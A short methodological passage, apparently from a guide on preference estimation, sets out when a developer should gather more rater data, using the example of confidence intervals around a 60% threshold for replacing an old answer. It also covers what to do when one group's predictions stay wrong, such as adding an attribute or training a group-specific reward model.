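The developer should collect more target data when the interval includes a value that would change the decision. Under the earlier 60% rule for replacing an old answer, an interval from 56% to 72% calls for more data, but one from 61% to 71% does not. The developer also needs more data when a large group has few held-out raters, or when a new language model fails the test of average error. If the estimates are already precise but one group's predictions are still wrong, more comparisons of the same kind won't help, and the developer needs a new attribute, a separate adjustment for that group, or a reward model trained on the group's choices.
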